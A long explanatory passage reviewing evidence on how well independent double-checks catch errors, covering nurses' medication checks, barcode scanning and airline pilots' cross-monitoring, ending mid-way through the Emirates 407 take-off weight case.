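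The other rows fit the same explanation. Both checklists listed each pump setting separately, and nurses caught most of those errors. For the label and the order, the checklists had only an instruction to check one against the other, with no list of details to compare, and nurses caught about half of the mismatches. The last row covers clinically wrong orders. White and colleagues had added a large stop sign to the new checklist, with a question about whether the order made sense given everything the nurse knew, but nurses using it caught none of the 30 wrong orders. Specific wording works for mistakes that someone has foreseen and can describe as a comparison between two items, but judging a whole treatment plan requires knowledge that a reminder does not supply.

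The researchers also tried to make the check more independent. The unit wanted the second nurse to copy the settings from the pump before she saw the order, but the old form began with items that appear only on the order and label, so nurses looked back and forth between all three and knew what to expect on the screen. The new form started with the pump's prompts, in the sequence they appear, but nurses did not catch more pump errors with it. White and colleagues suspect that the bias had moved to a later step. A nurse who had copied down a wrong rate might still see what she expected when she compared her notes with the order.

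The new checklist took slightly less time than the old one (1 minute 55 seconds against 2 minutes 16 seconds, not a significant difference), even though the nurse now had to walk to the bedside. For wrong-patient errors, adding a line of text was far more effective than adding a second person is likely to be.

### From the simulation to the ward

When researchers plant the errors, they know how many there were to catch and can give every nurse comparable problems. But the choice of errors largely determines the result. In White's experiment the catch rate ranged from 0 to 90 percent depending on the type of error, so checkers would look much better in a simulation with many wrong pump settings than in one with many unsuitable orders. The apparent benefit of a second nurse also depends on the mix, because she can catch a colleague's arithmetic slip more easily than an error that comes from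 a label they both read.

Errors are also far more common in a simulation than on a ward. The 2026 trial had more than one planted error for every two doses, whereas in the insulin trial about one dose in a hundred had an error other than bad timing. A nurse who has just found several errors has good reason to look for another, while a nurse on a ward may check hundreds of syringes without finding any. Participants in a simulation also know that researchers are watching them. Both differences probably raise catch rates for single and double checks, so the comparison between the two may apply to wards better than the rates themselves do. But social loafing could well be worse on a ward, where each nurse has more reason to expect no errors and nobody is recording what she misses.

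People can also skip steps in a double-check while being watched. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids with doctors as well as nurses taking part, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item completed most often.

Still, suppose the overall result of the 2026 trial holds on a ward where 1 dose in 100 has an error. Of the 100 errors in 10,000 doses, single-checking lets 34 through and independent double-checking lets 22 through. If each double-check takes seven minutes, as in the insulin trial, the hospital uses about 100 hours of work for each additional error it stops. That much work may be justified to prevent a tenfold overdose of morphine, but it plainly isn't to prevent a slightly late antibiotic.

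None of these trials was designed to show whether double-checking reduces harm to patients. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2020 systematic review, found no study that had investigated this. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year British research programme, begun in January 2025, to find out whether hospitals can cut back on double-checks without increasing harm to patients. The researchers will first watch how nurses do the checks and design a safe way of single-checking. They then plan a cluster trial, in which whole groups of staff and patients switch to the new method, some at once and the rest later.

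## How double-checking works on hospital wards

Before Westbrook ran her trial, her team observed these checks in a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications followed 298 nurses on nine wards and recorded them giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The hospital's policy required an independent double-check for most medicines and explained each nurse's steps, with a flow chart.

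The observers noted how the nurses checked each dose and what the child received. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared these notes with the child's records to find errors. The reviewer counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules as an error, except for mistakes in timing.

The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent double-check for 36 of them (1.0 percent) and a primed one for 3,296 (92.5 percent). They skipped the check or left it incomplete for the other 231 (6.5 percent). The observers called a check primed if the first nurse gave away a detail at even one step, whether she only mentioned the drug's name or recited the whole dose.

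Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses. These were doses of medicines that hospitals consider less risky, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Nurses double-checked 416 of these doses (26 percent), seven of them independently.

| | Double-check mandatory | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses with a completed double-check | 3,332 of 3,563 | 416 of 1,577 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
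| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |
| Odds ratio for a more severe error | 0.86 (0.65–1.15) | 0.75 (0.57–0.99) |

The odds of an error are the chance that a dose has one divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds were lower with a double-check. Westbrook's team adjusted the ratios for 13 characteristics of the patients, the nurses and the circumstances. Severity means how much harm the reviewer thought an error could do, whether or not it harmed the child.

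The Sydney error rate for mandatory checks is more than 200 times the rate in the geriatric trial from the previous section, where staff reported about 3 errors per 1,000 doses. The two hospitals used different medicines and the researchers defined errors differently, but a gap this large suggests that staff report only a small fraction of the errors they make.

### What the mandatory checks achieved

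Where the policy required a double-check, doses with and without one had almost the same error rate, but the interval for the odds ratio is also consistent with a modest benefit. If half of the doses without a double-check contained an error, an odds ratio of 0.89 would bring that down to 47 percent, and the ends of the interval would correspond to 39 and 55 percent. Primed double-checks might therefore prevent up to about a fifth of these errors, or add up to about a tenth. The one-third reduction that independent double-checks achieved in the 2026 trial would bring the figure down to 33 percent, which is below this range.

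Some of the errors also couldn't have been caught by any check made beforehand. A second nurse who approves a syringe at the medicine cupboard can't tell that her colleague will inject it too fast at the bedside. The more errors of this kind the reviewer counted, the less effective double-checking appeared.

The 36 independently double-checked doses are too few to determine whether independence helped. If half of the primed doses contained an error and independent double-checks removed a third of those errors, we would expect errors in 12 of the 36. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent, so even a benefit this large could go undetected. Westbrook's team therefore combined the independent double-checks with the primed ones in the analysis. The study does show that nurses rarely carry out an independent double-check, even under a detailed policy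 and with an observer nearby.

### Why the optional checks look better

The two odds ratios in the table are too close together to show that double-checks work when nurses choose them but not when hospitals require them. If the true effect were the same for both groups of medicines, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 3 times in 10. The medicines also differ. The mandatory group had twice as many errors per dose, and many of those errors were probably harder to spot than a wrong amount of an oral antibiotic.

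Nurses who ask for a check that nobody requires may be more careful nurses who would have made fewer errors even without it. The researchers adjusted for things they could record, such as experience and multitasking, but had no measure of conscientiousness.

The types of error count against this explanation. Among medicines for which double-checking was optional, nurses made 17.3 dose errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 29.0 without one. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 12 other errors per 100 doses with a double-check and about 8 without. A careful nurse should make fewer errors of every kind, whereas a colleague who mainly catches wrong amounts would reduce only the dose errors. This is only a hint, because the figures are not adjusted and nurses were more likely to double-check medicines that patients don't swallow, which can go wrong in other ways.

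The nurse may instead have asked for a check because something about the dose worried her. That would fit the finding that nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to request an optional check. Doses that worry a nurse probably contain more errors than routine ones, so checking them more often would make double-checking look less effective than it is. Her worry may also improve the check, because telling a colleague that she's unsure about an amount primes the colleague to look for a mistake rather than to agree.

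### What the checks cost

Each double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or 7.9 minutes if the medicine went into a vein. That excludes the time the first nurse spent looking for a second nurse. The hospital gives about 1,800 doses a day, and Westbrook's team estimated that mandatory checks used 133 hours of nursing time daily, at a cost of 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. That time is equivalent to about 17 nurses each spending an eight-hour shift on checks every day.

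The time double-checking takes varies a lot between wards. In the geriatric trial, Kruse and colleagues estimated that using one nurse instead of two would save 17 hours per 1,000 doses. In Sydney, checking took about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Children's medicines often require calculations and dilutions, which may explain part of the difference.

Computers can make a double-check take longer. During the study, the Sydney hospital was introducing an electronic medication system that required both nurses to log on to sign for a check. The odds that nurses would complete a mandatory double-check were 28 percent lower with this system than with paper charts.

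### Why nurses share the answer or skip the check

The Sydney nurses may have shared the answer so often partly because some checks are hard to do independently. Vague rules can't explain it, although some of the nurses may not have read the policy. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, distinguish between calculating an answer and comparing two pieces of information. A second nurse can calculate a dose without knowing her colleague's result. But to compare a label with an order, she must read one of them first, and then she expects the other to match. They conclude that a comparison can't be fully independent, and suggest ways to weaken the expectation, such as reading the digits of a pump rate from right to left.

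The dose calculation is the best opportunity for an independent double-check, but nurses often skip that check. Alsulami observed 2,000 doses in a British children's hospital that required two nurses to check every medicine. According to Zhao and colleagues, the nurses completed 11 of the 15 steps at least 90 percent of the time but independently double-checked the dose calculation less than a third of the time.

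Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip double-checking rules and how hospitals have tried to change this. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85 percent named interruptions as an obstacle, 83 percent named workload and staff shortages, and 65 percent said a second nurse was not always available. Newly qualified nurses in Australia double-checked medicines 97 percent of the time when preparing them in the medication room, where colleagues were already gathered, but 80 percent at the bedside.

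Nurses also skip a check when they think the risk is low. Dutch nurses said they were less likely to ask for one if they had given the drug often or recently. In an Australian children's hospital, nurses admitted to skipping the identity check when they knew the child.

These reasons for skipping checks could bias the Sydney comparison in either direction. Nurses who skip a check because they give the drug every day probably make fewer errors with it than average, which would hide a benefit of double-checking. If they skip it because the ward is overwhelmed, they probably make more errors, which would exaggerate the benefit. Nurses give both reasons, and nobody knows how many of the 231 incomplete or missing checks were due to each.

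Training doesn't help much if no colleague is free. Zhao and colleagues describe a neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia that gave its nurses lectures, posters, feedback and a written procedure. A second nurse checked the calculation for 79 percent of doses in the first measurements, but for only 5 percent a year later. The researchers blamed a shortage of second nurses and a reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues.

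### Deference and shared responsibility

Some double-checks fail even though both nurses are present. Armitage (2008), in *Double checking medicines*, drew on 991 reports of drug errors and 40 interviews with health professionals. He identified four problems: lack of time, deference to authority, a reduced sense of responsibility, and automatic processing, in which people perform a check without thinking about it.

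Deference can affect a double-check before it starts. Junior nurses in New Zealand told researchers that they hesitated to ask a senior colleague for a check because they feared annoying her or seeming to question her expertise. They may therefore ask whoever is most approachable instead of whoever is most likely to find a mistake.

Responsibility becomes unclear when nobody is sure what the second person is supposed to do. In *Double checking*, Hewitt, Chreim and Forster (2015) used 85 interviews to study how health care practitioners understand the procedure and what weaknesses they see in it. Practitioners described the procedure as inconsistent. If one nurse thinks the check covers the calculation and the other thinks it covers only the label, both can sign in good faith even though nobody has redone the calculation.

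*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) reports a survey of nurses in three Swiss hospitals, to which 274 of 389 replied. Half of the respondents agreed that a double-check shares responsibility, and 95 percent found it reassuring to know that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. Schwappach and colleagues suggest that part of the value of a double-check may be emotional, because it spreads the burden of giving toxic drugs.

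The survey doesn't clearly show that reassurance makes nurses less careful, which would be social loafing. Two-thirds of the nurses said they were especially vigilant when a drug required a double-check, because the requirement meant the drug must be dangerous. Only 15 percent admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, though 30 percent said that some of their colleagues did.

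A double-check can also fail when two nurses discuss the mistake itself. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a double-check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and did not recognise that it was wrong. Resuscitation is far more hurried than a routine medication round, so these failures are weak evidence of how often ordinary checks fail.

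### What nurses' own reports cannot show

Ninety-four percent of the Swiss nurses were convinced that their own unit's way of double-checking was beneficial, and 80 percent expected threats to patients to rise considerably without double-checks. But 45 percent agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check, and 28 percent agreed that the check is often a superficial routine.

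The nurses were just as confident in themselves, and 83 percent were sure that they would detect every important inconsistency. In the 2026 trial, even pairs of nurses missed more than a fifth of the planted errors. The trial involved different nurses doing a different job, but there is still reason to expect overconfidence, because a nurse remembers the errors she caught and usually never hears about the ones she missed.

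Nurses' opinions also change as they get used to a practice. Schwappach and colleagues cite a study of nurses who strongly opposed single-checking before their hospital introduced it. A year and a half later they welcomed it and felt more accountable for the medicines they gave. This shows that they found single-checking tolerable, but it doesn't show whether the practice was safe.

Incident reports have a different weakness, which is that they count errors but not how many doses were double-checked. *Double checking the administration of medicines*, a 2012 systematic review by Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, describes a children's hospital in Glasgow where staff reported 195 medication errors in 65 months. 130 happened despite a double-check, 58 happened without one, and staff were unsure about the other seven. Whether these figures count against double-checking depends on what share of all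 doses the nurses double-checked. If they double-checked 90 percent, a double-checked dose was a quarter as likely to lead to a reported error as one that wasn't double-checked. If they double-checked half, it was more than twice as likely. The two risks are equal at 69 percent.

Hospitals that drop double-checking have the same difficulty judging the result. Westbrook's team cites a cancer centre in Singapore that made the check optional after it had become a "ritualistic chant". Staff reported six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year after. The drop might mean that single-checking is safer, but it might equally mean that nurses report fewer mistakes when no second person knows about them.

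Hospitals' own records of whether nurses double-check may be unreliable too, because a co-signature only shows that a second person signed. Besides the unit in Malaysia, Zhao and colleagues describe three hospitals that tried to get nurses to follow the rule. All three reported large improvements, based on signatures, inspections, nursing records or staff reports. In Malaysia, researchers watched nurses without their knowledge and found the drop from 79 to 5 percent. Four hospitals are too few to prove that paperwork overstates how often nurses double-check.

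Comparisons based on self-reported errors can be misleading. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, compares 89 units by how they check drugs during preparation. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked everything (interval 2.11 to 18.6). But units that didn't double-check at all did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything, and it is hard to see why checking some drugs would be worse than checking none. Units with many errors may have started double-checking their riskiest drugs in response, or staff in the units that checked only high-alert drugs may have been more willing to report mistakes.

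### Two systematic reviews and a reply

Two reviews have collected the research on whether double-checking reduces errors. Alsulami and colleagues searched for studies published up to October 2010 and found 16, only three of which quantified errors. They concluded that the evidence could neither support nor refute the practice. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, by Koyama, Westbrook and three colleagues, covers 13 studies published up to October 2018 and rates three of them as good quality.

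One of those three was Alsulami's observation of 2,000 doses, which measured how well nurses followed the procedure but did not compare error rates. In another, observers in a Finnish hospital recorded 1,058 doses given to 122 adults. The odds of an error were less than half as high for double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.44, interval 0.27 to 0.72). The effect was much larger than in Sydney, but it's not clear what kind of check the hospital used. Koyama and colleagues list the Finnish checks as independent, while Westbrook's later article on the Sydney wards says the Finnish researchers did not define double-checking.

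The remaining good-quality study was the simulation by Douglass and colleagues. The odds ratio for catching the dosing error was 5.0 in favour of double-checking, but the confidence interval (0.90 to 27.74) included 1, so the reviewers counted the study as showing no significant association. They also noted that the double-checking nurses gave insulin while the single-checking nurses gave a sedative. The double-checkers may have been more alert because insulin is known as a dangerous drug.

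That left one significant result among the good-quality studies, and the reviewers judged the evidence insufficient. ISMP replied that weak studies of badly performed checks do not show that well-performed checks fail. It pointed out that six of the 13 studies had measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. Few of the studies distinguished independent double-checks from primed ones, and only two examined double-checks used selectively for high-alert drugs, as ISMP recommends.

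ISMP also made the stronger claim that all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double-checking. If double-checking made no difference, the chance of all seven favouring it would be 1 in 128. But at least two of the seven are doubtful. One compared reported errors at an Australian hospital over seven months of double-checking and seven months of single-checking. Koyama and colleagues report four errors with double-checking and five with single-checking, while Alsulami and colleagues report the reverse. In the other, a study of 12 rural American hospitals, a larger share of errors reached the patient with double-checking (nine of ten) than with single-checking (16 of 23). If double-checking made no difference, at least five of seven studies would favour it by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

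Counting favourable results also gives biased studies the same weight as others. In the insulin trial at Cleveland Clinic, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers found the other group's errors by reviewing patients' records. Nurses overlook or leave out many of their own errors, so this difference made double-checking look more effective than it was. Even with this bias, the overall reduction in errors was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for differences between individual nurses (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.59 to 1.21).

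ISMP is right that none of this proves double-checking useless. The reviewers overstate their case in claiming "an absence of effectiveness", since most of the studies they reviewed were too small or too poorly measured to detect an effect. But ISMP's argument applies only to the check described in its guidance, and a hospital can't ensure that nurses do that check just by writing a policy. In Sydney, the policy described the check in detail, but nurses carried it out for 1 percent of the doses that required it.

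The Sydney data, which appeared after this exchange, weaken the case for requiring double-checks on most medicines, a policy ISMP never supported. They are weaker evidence about what ISMP does advise. The hospital required a double-check for 69 percent of the doses in the study, so its nurses were working under the overload that ISMP warns about. Nurses who had to check only a few dangerous drugs might take the trouble to do it independently. The insulin trial comes closest to testing this, and its results are not encouraging, but its measurements are too flawed to settle the question. The 2026 trial supports ISMP's advice better, though only for experienced nurses.

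### Barcode scanning

ISMP wants hospitals to consider barcode scanning before they ask a second nurse to check. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the computer compares both with the electronic record and warns the nurse of any mismatch. Nurses in Dutch hospitals told researchers that such a system completed five of their seven checking steps and saved time.

The study of rural American hospitals offers a small comparison on real wards. Koyama and colleagues give the number of errors that still reached the patient under each method:

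| Method of checking | Errors that reached the patient | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode scanning | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Single check | 16 of 23 | 70% |
| Double-check | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The difference between single and double checks could easily be due to chance. Scanning did better than double-checking, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1 time in 100 if the two were equally good. But nobody assigned the methods at random, and hospitals may have used double-checks for medicines whose errors are harder to catch. Koyama and colleagues rated the study as poor quality. The study gives some reason to prefer scanners, but it does not reliably estimate how many errors they prevent.

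The stronger argument for scanning is that a scanner and a nurse miss different errors. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that the same noise or confusing drug label can mislead both nurses in a double-check, and that both may expect to see the right answer. A scanner avoids several causes of dependence. It reads a code, so similar drug names don't affect it, and it gives the same warning to a senior nurse as to a junior one.

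Barcode scanning does not catch errors in the order itself. If a doctor orders ten times the right dose, the scanner confirms that the medicine matches the order. A basic scanner also cannot check a pump's settings, and ISMP still favours a second nurse for that check.

A rough calculation shows what a hospital can gain by dividing the work in this way. Imagine 100 errors, half of them wrong drugs or wrong patients and half wrong pump settings, and a second nurse who catches 60 percent of each kind. She catches 60 errors. A scanner that catches 90 percent of the first kind and none of the second catches only 45. But if the nurse leaves the labels to the scanner and checks only the pumps, they catch 75 between them. Having her check the labels as well would add just three more, even if her misses were independent of the scanner's. (The catch rates are invented, and a nurse with less to check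 might do better than 60 percent.)

Only 34 percent of the Swiss nurses agreed that technical solutions such as barcode scanning would be better than double-checks by people. Nurses who had used scanners, for instance with blood products, believed in double-checking slightly less strongly than those who had not, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Using scanners may have changed their minds, or units with scanners may already have come to rely less on people for checking.

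Koyama and colleagues also warn that workarounds and inconsistent use often undermine scanning. For example, a nurse might scan a spare copy of a wristband at her desk because the patient is asleep. The computer would report a match even if she then walked to the wrong bed.

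## How pilots check each other on airline flights

Unlike nurses, who often skip a double-check because they can't find a free colleague, airline pilots always have a colleague in the next seat. The question for pilots is how many errors that colleague catches.

Between 2005 and 2008, Ben Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the airline's procedures that he could see, however small. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports 899 of these, or about 15 per flight. The paper calls them deviations rather than errors because some were sensible. For example, a pilot may make a callout late because a controller is speaking to him.

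Only 18 percent of the deviations were corrected or even discussed, which Dismukes and Berman call "disquieting". The other pilot caught 63 percent of those, or about 11 percent of all deviations. The pilot who had made the deviation caught some of the rest, air traffic controllers caught 17 deviations, and Berman himself had to speak up about 11.

### Which errors the crews caught

Catch rates vary widely around the average of 18 percent. The table gives the three main categories and some of the types within them. "Primary procedures" are the tasks of operating the aircraft, such as setting an altitude or talking to a controller.

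| Type of deviation | Trapped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Primary procedures** | 111 of 314 | 35% |
| Autopilot control panel | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Communication with air traffic control | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Aircraft system set wrongly | 32 of 62 | 52% |
| Planning for contingencies | 3 of 57 | 5% |
| **Checklists** | 28 of 194 | 14% |
| Checklist not started | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| Answer given without looking | 7 of 43 | 16% |
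| **Monitoring** | 22 of 391 | 6% |
| Callout late or omitted | 12 of 211 | 6% |
| Verification omitted | 1 of 113 | 1% |

Almost two-thirds of the deviations were faults in the checking itself, in using a checklist or in monitoring. Nobody has the job of checking the checks, so it isn't surprising that crews corrected few of these faults. The 35 percent correction rate for primary procedures is a better measure of how often a crew catches an ordinary mistake.

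Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots catch the deviations whose effects are easiest to notice. Both pilots can see a wrong number on the autopilot's control panel, and a controller can hear a wrong readback. But when a pilot fails to verify a colleague's entry, nothing in the cockpit changes. Poor planning is just as hard to notice. On one flight, a controller reported that braking on the runway was only fair, and neither pilot recalculated the landing distance.

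Some deviations were also impossible to correct in time. The monitoring pilot must call "one thousand to go" shortly before an automatic chime sounds. Berman recorded 137 cases of this call being made after the chime or not at all, and he and Dismukes estimate that pilots missed it about a third of the time. The pilot flying can't know the call has been missed until the chime sounds, when it is too late to correct it.

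The chime alerts both pilots, but it depends on the altitude they have set, so relying on it can leave a wrong setting unnoticed. If they set 10,000 feet when the controller said 11,000, the chime won't reveal the mistake, but a pilot who remembers the clearance might notice it.

### Answering without looking

Airline crews usually check their switches twice. A pilot first sets them from memory in a fixed order, called a flow. Then the pilots go through a checklist of the most important items, and the one who answers is supposed to look at each item again.

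In 43 cases, a pilot answered without looking properly. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), an article for pilots, describes a captain who answered "Closed" when the first officer, who is second in command, asked about the doors. The captain was looking down at his flight bag, and the rear cargo door was open. The first officer noticed. Another captain looked straight at a switch and said "On" when it was off.

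They offer several explanations. The pilot may remember setting the switch a minute earlier and answer from that memory. He may also confuse this flight with one of the many others on which he set the same switch. Even if he looks, he may see the position he expects, especially if he is rushing. The answer can also become so automatic that he doesn't realise he hasn't checked.

The flow and the checklist are therefore not independent, even though the pilot goes through the same items twice. If he wrongly believes he set a switch, that belief can also lead him to give the wrong answer on the checklist. In another 48 cases, pilots skipped or shortened the flow and worked straight from the checklist. They then looked at most items once instead of twice and missed the items that were only in the flow. Someone corrected this in only one case.

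Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, so he may have missed some glances at a switch and counted others that didn't happen. He was also the only observer, so nobody could test whether a second observer would have recorded the same deviations. He and Dismukes recommend that pilots point to each item as they answer, which one pilot did without being told to, but they did not test whether this catches more errors.

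Airlines have tried to train pilots to monitor better. According to Sumwalt and colleagues, instructors at US Airways introduced subtle faults in the simulator, such as an autopilot that failed to level off. Trainees usually missed the first faults but had learned to watch for them by about the third session. The airline had no figures yet on whether this carried over to real flights. In the airline's own audit, crews who discussed the approach only after starting their descent made 1.6 times more errors during the rest of the flight than crews who discussed it earlier. Talking during the descent may have distracted them from monitoring, but crews who leave the discussion late may also be less organised generally.

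### Captains and first officers

Captains were much better at correcting first officers than the reverse. Monitoring captains corrected 27.9 percent of first officers' deviations, while monitoring first officers corrected 12.1 percent of captains' deviations. The two ranks made about the same number of deviations, so captains did not have more to correct.

Berman could not tell whether first officers failed to notice the captain's deviations or noticed them and said nothing. Dismukes and Berman cite simulator studies suggesting that some of the difference is due to first officers' reluctance to speak up. Captains tended to correct the other pilot with commands, while first officers used hints. First officers were also less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain.

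Pilots also stayed silent for reasons other than rank. In the same simulator studies, both captains and first officers most often said they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to mention. The second most common reason was that they hadn't noticed it. A first officer who objects to every late callout may make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so may discourage the first officer from speaking up about anything else. A good colleague would probably have let some of the untrapped deviations pass.

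But pilots also kept quiet about serious matters. Airlines require an aircraft to be at the right speed, on the right path and properly set up for landing by a certain height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. If it is not, the crew must break off the approach and try again. Eight of the 60 crews landed despite failing this test at the last permitted height. All eight got the aircraft under control before touchdown, one of them only 200 feet above the ground. Monitoring pilots left out required callouts during these approaches, perhaps because they feared distracting their colleague or assumed he already knew.

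The gap between captains and first officers may have other causes too. Captains usually have more flying experience, which might help them notice errors. They may also choose to fly in bad weather themselves, which would leave first officers monitoring on the flights with the least time for it. With only 60 flights, Dismukes and Berman could not separate these explanations from deference.

Crews on their first flight together made 22.4 deviations on average, against 14.2 for other crews. Only eight crews were flying together for the first time, and the difference in total deviations was not quite statistically significant, but these crews made significantly more deviations in primary procedures (10.1 against 4.7). The figures show no sign that pilots who know each other well become too trusting, but they count the deviations pilots made, not how many they caught.

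### Why other studies find higher catch rates

Two earlier studies, both cited by Dismukes and Berman, found that crews caught a much larger share of errors. Klinect and colleagues reported in 1999 that crews caught 36 percent of the errors seen in line audits, in which trained observers ride along on normal flights to assess an airline's safety. Thomas and Petrilli reported in 2006 that crews in a flight simulator detected and actively managed 63 percent of errors.

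The audits and Berman's flights are similar enough to compare. Klinect's observers recorded 1.84 errors per flight on 314 flights, while Berman recorded 15 deviations per flight. Crews in the audits therefore trapped about 0.7 errors per flight (36 percent of 1.84), and Berman's crews trapped 2.7 deviations (18 percent of 15). Berman's crews trapped about four times as many per flight but a smaller share, because he recorded about eight times as many deviations. Many of these were small faults in checking that an auditor would probably have ignored, so the crews in the two studies could well have been equally skilled.

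The simulator figure is harder to compare. Errors that a crew "detected and actively managed" may not be the same as errors that it corrected, and a simulator does not reproduce all the pressures of a real flight. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, as nurses do in a simulation with planted errors.

All three figures depend on what the observers chose to count, so none is a general catch rate for pilots. They also lack a comparison with a pilot working alone. The 2026 nursing trial compared double checks with single checks, but nobody knows how many of their own errors airline pilots would have caught without a colleague.

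### How much the missed deviations mattered

Fifteen deviations per flight is a small fraction of the number a crew could make. At one of the airlines, the checklists contained 197 items and responses, and a pilot could get each one wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman therefore estimate that crews deviated on well under 1 percent of their opportunities. The rate was much higher for some steps, such as the "one thousand to go" call, which pilots missed a third of the time.

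Most deviations also had no visible consequence. Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights, and 460 (89 percent) did nothing except weaken a safeguard. Another 12 led to further errors, and 44, or about 1.4 per flight, put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly. None of these flights ended in an accident, which Dismukes and Berman credit to aviation's overlapping protections. If a crew misses a level-off, the autopilot has usually been programmed correctly and will level the aircraft anyway. If it hasn't, a controller or a collision-warning system may still alert the crew.

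It is hard for a pilot to learn that his monitoring has slipped. If he doesn't verify his colleague's altitude setting, the flight usually continues normally, because the setting is nearly always right. Sumwalt and colleagues add that when a first officer stops entering data to watch where the aircraft is taxiing, the captain may notice the delay but not the added safety.

### Accident and incident records

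Accident investigations suggest that the second pilot is a much less effective check. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had blamed the crew. Sumwalt and colleagues report that 84 percent of these accidents involved inadequate monitoring or a failure to challenge an error. The NTSB identified 70 such failures, and in 53 of them a pilot failed to catch an error that had helped cause the accident.

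We can't use these figures to estimate how often the second pilot catches errors, because the NTSB examined only flights on which he had not. Suppose pilots make 1,000 errors that would each cause a crash if nobody caught them. There are ten crashes if the second pilot catches 990 of the errors, and 500 crashes if he catches only 500. In both cases, investigators find a failed check in every crash.

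In 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 crashed after maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin pressure control on manual. The pilots missed this during their preparations and on two checklists, and later passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died. On one of Berman's flights, also in a 737, the first officer forgot to set the pressurisation system for flight, and both pilots then missed the mistake on two checklists that covered it. That flight ended safely, so without an observer in the cockpit there would probably be no record of the two failed checks.

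Pilots' reports about their own mistakes have a similar bias, though they include many flights that did not end in an accident. A pilot who corrects a colleague's altitude setting within two seconds has no incident to report. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues examined 200 reports of poor monitoring that pilots submitted to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1992 and 1996. All 200 involved some adverse consequence for safety, most often flying at the wrong altitude.

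We can still use the reports to see who eventually noticed the errors that got past the first checks. Of the 187 reports with this information, 100 list the crew, 84 list air traffic controllers and 23 list onboard warning systems, with some listing more than one. So controllers caught nearly as many errors as the two pilots together. Controllers see the aircraft's altitude on their own screens and know what clearance they gave, so they don't depend on what the pilots heard or set.

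But this help often came late. In reports that gave a figure, the aircraft had strayed from its altitude by 1,100 feet on average, more than the 1,000 feet of vertical separation that controllers normally kept between aircraft in much of US airspace.

About three-quarters of the monitoring errors began while the aircraft was climbing, descending or about to descend. Pilots were often busy with another task, most commonly programming the flight computer. But 40 percent of the reports mentioned at most one other task, so giving pilots less to do would not prevent every lapse.

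Captains and first officers noticed these errors about equally often. This seems to conflict with Berman's observations, possibly because the NASA study counts only errors that somebody eventually noticed, usually after the aircraft had gone off course. A first officer may be slow to point out a captain's wrong setting and still speak up when the aircraft is 1,000 feet too low. The study also doesn't record how many errors each rank had a chance to catch.

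### A wrong take-off weight in Melbourne

A detailed accident investigation can show how several checks fail one after another, although accident records can't show what share of errors checks catch. On 20 March 2009, Emirates flight 407 was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai with 275 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), reconstructs the crew's preparations from the cockpit voice recorder.

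The first officer used a laptop to calculate the engine power and speeds for take-off. The aircraft's computer gave a weight of 361.9 tonnes, and he meant to add one tonne for late changes and enter 362.9. He entered 262.9 instead, probably because he hit the 2 key rather than the 3 next to it. The laptop's results were correct for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. He then copied the wrong weight and these results onto the flight plan.

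The airline's procedures included five checks that should have caught this:

1. **The captain checks the laptop entries silently.** He began by reading the runway details aloud. People were talking in the cockpit, and the first officer was about to confirm the departure route with air traffic control. The captain later said that he had been distracted, and investigators could not establish whether he finished the check.
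2. **The pilots compare the laptop's weight with the aircraft's computer aloud.** They left this out, probably because the captain was distracted and the first officer was busy with the controller.
3. **Both pilots silently compare the aircraft's computer with the flight plan.** The recorder could not capture a silent check, so nobody knows whether they did it. The wording of the procedure could also suggest that it was necessary only if the load had changed.
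4. **The first officer reads both weights aloud.** He read 361.9 from the computer. From the flight plan, where he had written 262.9, he read "326.9" and at once changed it to "362.9". He thought that he had copied the number wrongly, so he turned the 2 on the paper into a 3 and did not look at the laptop again. The captain heard two weights that agreed.
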